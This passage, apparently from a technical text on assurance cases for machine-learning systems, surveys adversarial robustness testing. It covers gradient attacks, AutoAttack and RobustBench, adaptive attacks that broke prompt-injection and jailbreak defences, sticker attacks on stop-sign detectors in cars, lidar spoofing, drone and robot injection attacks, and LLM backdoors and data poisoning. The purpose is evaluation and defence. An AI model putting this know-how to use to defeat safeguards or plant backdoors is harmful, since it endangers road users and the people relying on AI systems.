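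The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss. The search moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. $\mathrm{Proj}_S$ then moves any value outside the perturbation set $S$ to the nearest allowed value. The testers check the model's answer during the search and stop when it is wrong or the budget runs out.

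The search can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The small network from the discussion of formal verification, $f = h_2 - 2h_1$, has a margin of 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. If each input can change by up to 0.3, the input $(1.3, 0.7)$ is an adversarial example, with a margin of −0.2. If the testers use the negative of the margin as the loss and a step of 0.1, the search starts at $(1, 1)$ and lowers both inputs together until it reaches $(0.7, 0.7)$. The margin there is still 0.4, and the search stays at that point however many more steps they allow.

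The cause is the neuron $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. It is zero when the inputs are equal, and software normally treats its slope at that point as zero, so the gradient does not show that moving the inputs apart would help. A search from a random starting point succeeds whenever $x_1$ starts above $x_2$, which happens half the time. With ten random starts, all ten would fail in only about one test in a thousand.

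When the attack is a sticker, the testers update only the pixels it covers. They also average the gradient over random distances, angles and lighting. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this technique to attack randomised defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The loss for a detector must include every candidate box, or the search may suppress one detection of the sign and leave another.

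### Tools and what they produce

AutoAttack is a package of attacks for image classifiers that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it after finding that PGD often failed because of its fixed step size or its loss. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but can make the gradient of the usual loss round to zero. AutoAttack includes a loss that such scaling does not affect, and its PGD variants halve the step size when progress slows. The package runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones. The last attack uses only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

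Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

A run produces the altered pictures and a log. In a sample log from RobustBench, the model classifies 46 of 50 pictures correctly, and AutoAttack's first component makes it misclassify 19 of those, so robust accuracy is 54% (27 of 50). An ordinary PGD attack on the same model had given 58%.

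The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that IBM started, has a wider range of attacks, including poisoning. It returns altered inputs, and the tester designs the experiment. Armory, built for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, runs whole experiments from a configuration file that specifies the model, data, attack and measurements, so results are easier to repeat.

A well-known attack can be weak in a particular library. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same query limit. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART. Such differences often came from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A later release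 may correct them, so a test report has to give the library and version as well as the attack's name.

Language models need other tools because their inputs are text and someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful. Microsoft's PyRIT runs attack conversations, scores the replies and stores each exchange. Nvidia's garak sends known kinds of attack prompt and reports how often each succeeds. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a general evaluation framework that logs the prompts, replies and scores for every task. These logs are useful verification artefacts, but a scan with a fixed set of prompts measures resistance only to those prompts.

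### Clean and robust accuracy

RobustBench replaced an earlier AutoAttack leaderboard, which nobody maintains now, and accepts results from stronger attacks. The newest entries in its CIFAR-10 table date from 2024. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of 10 kinds of object, and CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds. In the results below, an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

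| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, leading entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, leading entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model loses only about one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered pictures, but attacks still cause it to misclassify about one in five of the pictures it normally gets right. On CIFAR-100, the gap between accuracy on unaltered and attacked pictures is larger, at 33 percentage points. The undefended model is the most accurate of the four on unaltered pictures but has no measured robustness to attack.

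The ranking depends on how hard somebody has tried to break each model. MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 table with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack alone, but a modified attack reduced this to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on a different model. To reduce such errors, Croce and colleagues exclude defences that standard attacks do not test well, such as classifiers with random components, including those that use randomized smoothing.

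*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the test is too severe, because simple detection algorithms recognise almost all pictures that AutoAttack alters at this setting. But AutoAttack does not try to evade those algorithms, and an attacker who knows about them can include them in the search. Detecting unmodified AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of security. A more serious limitation for road signs is that the leaderboard does not test attacks that use stickers.

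### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

An adaptive attack is one that testers design with knowledge of the defence it faces. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to evade ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that the adversarial examples remained but the gradient was no longer useful for finding them. Some of these defences used steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

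Developers responded by running their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen later defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without new techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this conclusion by measuring how well language-model agents can write attacks that break published image defences. If agents do this well, developers can run many more adaptive tests.

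Standard attack tools can still overestimate robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes classifiers with extra "dummy" classes that absorb attacks. AutoAttack counts a push into a dummy class as a success and stops, but the defended system does not treat that answer as an error. AutoAttack therefore never searches for a change that would cause real harm, and the measured robustness is too high. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of defences meant to stop attackers from recovering private training data.

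### The 2025 study of language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its developer's rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing them with a fixed list of old prompts or a general attack with little computing power.

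The team used four attack methods: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, and human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition. For each defence, the team chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave it a large amount of computation. They used the original papers' benchmarks where they could, added some of their own, and checked successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled too.

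| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
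| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Fixed attack prompts had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about the defence, and knowing its design and code raised that to 95%.

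The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. The comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person would do better than the search.

The benchmarks differ between defences, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. The study also provides little information about the resources an attack requires, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken at all. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but their results show that the near-zero figures are wrong as estimates of how these defences would perform against a determined attacker.

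### Making a failed attack more convincing

Testing cannot establish that every attack will fail, but testers can rule out many signs that their search for attacks was weak. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to attack the complete defence, adapt the loss function to it, and use several kinds of attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with simple attacks because it is easier to see why they failed.

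Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that gradient search is not working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An attack that can change the picture without limit still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

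In the two-input example, about one point in 54 within the allowed square defeats the network, so a random sample of 500 points would almost certainly expose the problem. Doubling the number of search steps, another common check, would not expose it, because the search is stuck. Random sampling is much less useful for pictures, where failures may be extremely rare. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of the five signs and still have obfuscated gradients.

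A more active check is to plant a failure and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer. They train the new layer to give one answer for pictures close to the original and another for a few randomly chosen pictures at the limit of the allowed change. This guarantees that adversarial examples exist, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim about the original network. They also run a purely random attack to check that the planted failures are not too easy to find.

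The attacks originally used to test thirteen published defences failed this check in eleven cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. An attack needs to pass the check, but passing does not prove that it is strong enough, because real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones.

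Independent testers help because developers want their defence to survive. Croce and colleagues rerun the standard evaluation for RobustBench instead of accepting the submitted figures. But Nasr and colleagues point out that the people who design a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses. A manufacturer can use both developers and independent testers, provided the independent team receives the model, the code and the developers' failed attempts.

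The testers should also state how much effort they put into the attacks. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. A safety case whose pass mark is based on attack effort needs this information even when every attack fails, because a week of failed attacks by experts supports a stronger claim than an hour of failed attacks with default settings.

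### A test report for the stop-sign detector

A report on the detector should contain enough for another team to repeat the test and challenge its conclusion:

- **System:** the exact model file, any image processing before or after it, and the detection threshold.
- **Threat model:** the permitted sizes, shapes, colours and positions of stickers, the range of distances and lighting, how the testers decided that a sign was still plain to a human driver, and what the attacker knows.
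- **Test signs:** how the testers chose them, and how many the detector finds without stickers.
- **Attacks:** each attack's library, version, loss, step size, restarts and random seeds, and any changes made for this detector.
- **Effort:** search steps, queries, computing time, and the testers' skills and working hours.
- **Results:** every sticker that worked and every configuration tried, including unsuccessful ones, with a curve of success rate against sticker size.
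- **Checks:** the five warning signs, the planted-failure test, and whether a larger budget changed the result.

The curve should extend to stickers large enough to make the detector miss the sign every time. If the detector still finds a sign that a sticker covers completely, something is wrong with the test.

Carlini and colleagues also ask testers to count an attack as successful on a picture if any of the attacks tried works on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 10 of 100 pictures of signs, with no overlap. An attacker can choose whichever attack works on each picture, so the success rate is 20%. A report that used only the higher of the two attacks' average success rates would give 10%.

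A successful test might support this hypothetical claim: "Two experts with full knowledge of the model spent 20 working days and 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and found no permitted sticker that made the detector miss any of 300 randomly chosen signs." By the zero-failure rule, the developer can add with 95% confidence that the same attack would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar signs. This bound does not apply to other attacks. The claim also covers only stickers added to digital pictures, so printed stickers need tests on a vehicle.

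If the testers find even one permitted sticker that works, subclaim 1 is false as written. The developer can retrain the detector or narrow the claim, for example by excluding stickers above a certain size. Testers need to try new attacks on a retrained detector as well as the old ones, because it may have learned to resist only the stickers in its training data.

New attacks can also undermine a report after the vehicle goes on sale. Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, expect successful attacks and treat each new one as a possible defeater, which reopens the claims it affects. If someone publishes a better way to design stickers, the developer of the stop-sign detector has to test the model file now in the cars against it, even if the original report had no errors.

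## Attack tests on complete systems

A sticker on a stop sign may fool the detector in most frames without preventing the vehicle from braking, because the planner acts on many frames and a few correct detections may be enough. A few false detections can also cause an emergency stop. Claims about what the vehicle does therefore need tests of the whole vehicle, or of a simulation that includes everything between the camera and the brakes.

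### From missed frames to missed stops

Self-driving software usually has a tracker between the detector and the planner. The tracker starts following an object after several consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses, so an isolated miss makes no difference. The effect of misses also depends on the car's distance from the object. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop. If its detector can find a sign from 80 metres, the attacker has to hide the sign for the first 52 metres of the approach, which takes the car 3.7 seconds, or about 110 frames. Later misses matter much less, because by then the car is either already braking or too close to stop in time.

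Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that make a detector miss a stop sign in individual frames also make the car fail to stop. They printed stop signs with the strongest published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. They then put these detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and controls, and ran ten approaches at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The best attack had a 71% success rate against its detector, but no attack made the car cross the stop line.

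The 71% is itself misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres that detector could not find an unattacked sign either. Much of the other attacks' success also came at distances too great to prevent the car from stopping in time. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames.

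Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work at the distances that matter for braking. The average rate of stop-sign violations rose from zero to around 70%. One redesigned pattern made the car run the sign in all ten approaches at 35 mph, although its average success rate against the detector was only 62%.

The results also depended on the braking rate and the tracker setting. With braking at 3.4 m/s², the original version of that pattern caused violations in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another. With braking at 6.0 m/s², it caused none under either setting. A developer who changes the braking software therefore has to repeat the attack tests, even if the detector stays the same.

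The simulation may understate the danger because it randomized whether the detector found the sign in each frame. A real sticker stays in place, so misses are likely to come in long runs, which make a tracker drop an object.

### Commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on cars that people can buy, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limit signs and one recognised both, making five functions to attack. The team reproduced three published sticker attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and built each against two public detectors, which gave six attack versions and 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle.

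The team drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the rest. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested research models.

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car. One was a version of RP2, which had the lowest published success rate on unfamiliar models, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars. Results on research models were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on the cars.

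An attacker who tried all six versions on the vulnerable car would find two that hid stop signs from it in every run, so the relevant result for a safety case about that car is 100%. The 6.67% figure does not describe the risk to any particular car.

Wang and colleagues investigated why most of the attacks on commercial cars failed. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

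Storing detected signs in memory makes it harder for an attack to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose the car has 20 separate chances to detect and store a sign. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed all 20 times. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A false sign has to be detected only once, so even with a 10% chance each time, the attack succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

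This arithmetic assumes that the 20 moments are independent, but the same sticker is present at each, so success at one makes success at the next more likely. If the outcomes were completely dependent, the chances would stay at 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. The chances also depend on the number of moments. A car that covers 80 metres at 50 km/h has 20 moments if it needs about 0.3 seconds to store a sign. If it needs a full second, it has about six, and the chance of hiding the sign rises to 53%.

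Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate system-level success from detector tests. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ equal segments and measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, the estimated chance of hiding it is

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

For false signs, the estimate is $1 - \prod_i (1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$, where the exponent is the number of detection moments in each segment. One segment where a hiding attack nearly always fails is enough to make the whole attack fail. The table gives the results for attackers with full knowledge of the detector, averaged over several speeds and storage times.

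| Hiding attack | Average success against the detector | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

For false signs made with SIB, the corresponding estimate was 87.6%.

Memory cannot fully explain the results on the commercial cars, because the one car without it resisted all six attack versions and the vulnerable car had it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

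The study's team transferred all its attacks from public detectors and never had access to the cars' own models. An attacker who buys the car and extracts its model, or uses its display to see which stickers come closest to working, may do better. Three failed attempts are also weak evidence about any one combination, since the zero-failure rule allows a true success rate of up to 63%.

The low speed probably helped the cars, because a car has far more chances to store the sign at 5 mph, when it takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, than at 35 mph, when it takes about three. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands.

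If faking a sign is easier, such attacks should work well on commercial cars, and one later study is consistent with this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make patterns that could pass for logos or graffiti but that detectors identify as signs. In a survey, 21% of people thought one of these images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. On two commercial cars, the patterns produced a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of drives.

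Both studies of commercial cars recorded what the car displayed but did not test whether it braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their false stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs and three older patterns caused none. The detector recognised one of these older patterns only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but an attacker who wants the car to stop needs the detection to come early.

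### Lidar, drones, robots and medical devices

The golf cart's designers relied on its lidar to cross-check the camera. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and an attacker can send it false pulses. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) describes a roadside device that tracks an approaching car's lidar and overwrites some of its readings. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h, the device hid a pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance.

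A second version of the attack, for lidars that mark their own pulses, succeeded 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. But even without an attack, the detector in that test found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at this distance, so the result is no evidence that the attack worked there.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at about 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made it stop from 15 km/h. The collision and the 60 km/h result come from separate experiments with different lidars, so the study did not demonstrate a high-speed crash. It does show that a developer can't assume the lidar will work correctly when somebody attacks the camera.

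Cars can also use lidar to estimate their position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that false pulses caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in real-world tests of three localisation algorithms. Designers might use a map of known stop signs as a backup for covered signs, but the map is less useful if the car's position estimate is wrong.

Drones are easier than cars to test all the way to a crash. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella carried by the person a drone was following. The pattern makes the tracker draw too small a box around its target, so the drone behaves as if the person were moving away and flies closer. Each movement changes the next camera image, so a test on recorded video cannot show whether the pattern keeps working as the drone approaches. On a drone the team built, with full knowledge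 of its tracking model, the attack always brought the drone close enough for capture, a further attack on its sensors, or a crash. The team also captured or crashed commercial drones with this attack, without knowledge of their software.

Robots that use language models can be attacked through written instructions as well as visual patterns. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs as indirect prompt injections against four such systems, including a drone looking for an emergency landing site and a real robotic vehicle. Plausible but false warnings can also keep a robot stopped or distracted, according to *AuthGuard-R* (2026). The stop-sign detector does not have this weakness, but a vehicle whose planner used a language model to read road signs could.

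*SAMD* (2026) analyzes the design of medical devices rather than attacking working equipment. It describes a tool that treats every system component as a possible entry point for false data, searches databases of known vulnerabilities, and uses language models to write attack scenarios. On five FDA-cleared devices, 95.3% of the scenario content was accurate, but only 63.2% of the retrieved vulnerabilities were relevant. The tool's output can help a team decide what to test, but it does not show that an attack would harm a patient.

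### Simulators and test rigs

Testers cannot repeat thousands of possible collisions on a road, so most system-level attack tests take place at least partly in simulation. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* distinguishes four levels of testing. In a fully virtual test, the software and its simulated surroundings both run on ordinary computers. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the vehicle's own hardware with artificial inputs. The third level takes place on a test track and the fourth on public roads. Realism generally increases at each level, but the tests become harder to control and repeat.

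*MetAdv* (2025) presents a platform that covers several of these levels. The platform builds on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and can connect the simulation to software alone, hardware or a whole vehicle. It includes 23 digital attacks and 10 physical ones.

An important feature of such a platform is a closed loop, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. Many attack studies instead replay recorded drives, in which the car cannot react. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) compares the two for an attack on cars that share sensor data. The attack had already worked on recorded data. In one closed-loop simulation, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the attack shifted that vehicle's apparent position out of the lane. This delayed braking in four of ten runs. In the worst run, the car was still moving at 22 km/h a tenth of a second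 before impact.

A single driving score can hide which kind of failure an attack caused. *AD²* (2026) measures attacks with a common score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs one stop sign scores 80, and so does a car that obeys every rule but gets stuck after 80% of the route. A safety case should therefore report stop-sign violations separately.

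Testing an attack on real hardware can create effects that a real attacker would not cause. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested five kinds of attack on small research cars in runs of 13 seconds. They recorded steering, processing time and frame rate, and suggest that each attack leaves a recognisable pattern in these measurements. The gradient search PGD slowed the car's computer considerably because the search ran on that computer, between the camera and the model. A sticker designed in advance would not cause this slowdown, so a runtime monitor that relied on slow processing would miss it.

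Evidence on how well simulated attacks match physical ones is mixed. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to shake a drone's camera so that the drone lost its target or switched to another. The attack succeeded in 93.6% of simulated trials and 95.5% of physical ones. The rates are close, but the simulated trials covered five trackers, and the physical figure combines bench and flight trials. The team measured how real camera mounts responded to sound before building the simulation, which probably helped the results match. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise reports that patches designed on a computer kept their effect after printing.

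*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) found a larger gap for robots that turn pictures and instructions directly into movements. Its patch made a physical robot fail every task tested, but attacks generally transferred less well to the physical setting than within simulation. Likely causes include clutter, motion blur and distorted perspective. *AdvScene* (2026) tries to reduce such gaps by rebuilding real places from photographs, since the hand-made scenes in ordinary simulators may not match the site where a system will operate.

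Simulators can miss ordinary faults too. The golf cart's spurious braking and its trouble with obstacles in the camera's blind spot appeared only when the real vehicle ran on rollers. The virtual tests were also hard to repeat, because the simulator ran slower than real time and its delays varied between runs. The test room also introduced artefacts. When shown a panel printed with the back of a car, the detector often identified it as a bed, perhaps because of the white space around the picture. If the panel had carried an attack pattern, the testers could easily have mistaken this error for a successful attack.

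### Tests for the stop-sign vehicle

At system level, the main failure is that the vehicle crosses the stop line without stopping. The developer also has to count unnecessary stops, because an attacker can cause them with false signs. A test plan might look like this:

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Approach clean signs at every permitted speed, in different light and on wet and dry roads | The vehicle crosses the line |
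| Simulated stickers | Film printed stickers, feed the detector's results into a closed-loop simulation, and vary speed, braking and tracker settings | The vehicle crosses the line |
| Attack on the whole system | Give expert attackers the model, tracker settings and braking distances, and let them design stickers for the critical part of the approach | Any permitted sticker makes the vehicle cross the line |
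| Hardware in the loop | Replay, delay and drop camera frames, and delete messages to the planner | The vehicle neither stops at the sign nor moves to a safe state |
| Test track | Drive the real vehicle towards the worst stickers from the earlier tests and a random sample of others | The vehicle crosses the line |
| False signs | Display patterns that people do not read as stop signs, some of them only briefly | The vehicle makes an unnecessary stop |
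| Combined attack | Attack the camera and lidar together | The vehicle crosses the line, or stops where that is dangerous |

The simulation should reproduce the order of hits and misses in the film instead of drawing each frame's result at random. If the vehicle stores signs in memory, the testers should also cover a real sign and remove a false one after the vehicle has detected them, to see how it responds.

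The track runs should cover many stickers. If the vehicle stops on all 300 approaches to one sticker, the developer learns very little about others. If the developer instead runs one approach to each of 300 stickers, drawn at random from a stated set, the zero-failure rule can be applied to the whole set.

The track tests also check the simulator, so they should include some stickers that the simulator predicted would be harmless. If the testers try only the predicted failures, they will learn where the simulator is too pessimistic but not which dangerous stickers it missed.

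## Evidence about training data, model files and suppliers

The track tests use stickers the testers chose, but a backdoor responds to a pattern only the attacker knows. The developer therefore needs other evidence for subclaim 2, that nobody has tampered with the data or the model in a way that makes the detector miss stop signs. The developer can document where the data and the model came from, train the model so that a few poisoned pictures cannot change its answers, or scan the finished model for signs of a backdoor.

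### Why tests cannot rule out a backdoor

Suppose the trigger is a 4-by-4 grid of patches on the sign, and each patch can be one of eight colours. There are $8^{16}$ such patterns, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 9,000 years, and the attacker might have used a different shape. A guided search is much faster, but an attacker can design a backdoor to defeat any search.

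*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to use a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor in any model. The attacker keeps the secret signing key, and a hidden part of the model checks whether faint details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see the hidden behaviour.

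Someone who has the model file might notice the extra checking step. But for some simpler learning methods based on random features, the paper describes a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This construction does not cover the deep networks used in cars, so it is a proof of concept and not a likely attack on the stop-sign detector.

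*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can recover a backdoor's trigger rule when the attacker could influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model had to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. Because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, the result is more useful for investigating an incident than for checking a new model for backdoors.

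### How few poisoned examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether having almost entirely clean training data protects a model from poisoning, as a supplier might argue. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, as is usual. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

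The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack took about the same number of documents on the smallest model, although that model was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the team fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

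A claim that 99.999% of the data is clean is therefore very weak evidence against a backdoor, because the largest poisoned training set in the study was cleaner than that. Spot checks are also weak evidence, because an auditor who read 10,000 of 260 million documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. A useful claim has to state the maximum number of examples an attacker could have added.

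The figure of 250 applies to simple backdoors in language models, so it cannot serve as a safe limit for a stop-sign detector. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

### Records of origin

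A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. If the compilers of a public dataset published a hash of each picture, the developer can detect any picture that someone has replaced since then. Hashes do not help if the attacker's picture was in the dataset from the start.

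Under ETSI's baseline standard, records for public training data should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI explains that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. When someone reports a poisoned website, the developer can check these records to see whether the detector's training pictures came from it. The standard also requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, and requires anyone who plans to use a released model to rerun its evaluations.

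Signing links the hashes to the signer's identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a signing tool that hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the supplier signs. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, maintains a library that does this for models of any format and size. The supplier can sign with its own private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online login.

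When a signer logs in, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account and records it in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a valid login token from a trusted provider is sufficient proof of identity. Anyone who steals the supplier's login can therefore sign a model in the supplier's name. The log does not prevent this, but a supplier who watches it can notice a certificate that nobody at the company requested.

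The person checking the signature can also make mistakes. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its models, has them specify whose signature they expect and which files the verification tool should ignore. If a user accepts any valid signature, an attacker can replace the model and sign the replacement. The tool also won't report changes to files the user told it to ignore.

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing, but not that it was harmless at that time. Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step lets each user trust the model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. For subclaim 2, this assumption is hard to justify. If an attacker poisoned the pictures a month before training, the supplier will sign the backdoored model in good faith and every later check will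 succeed. OpenSSF plans to let signatures include details such as the sources of the training data. This would make those details harder to alter later, but the supplier could still have got them wrong.

Four other kinds of record can fill some of the gaps:

- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. For a model, the build is the training run.
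- **An AI bill of materials** lists the datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries that went into a system.
- **Hardware attestation** uses a key inside a chip. The chip computes hashes of the software and model it loads and signs them, together with a fresh random number from the person checking, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
- **Cryptographic proofs of training or inference** let someone check a computation without repeating it. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model or data without revealing it, and then proves that the result follows from it.

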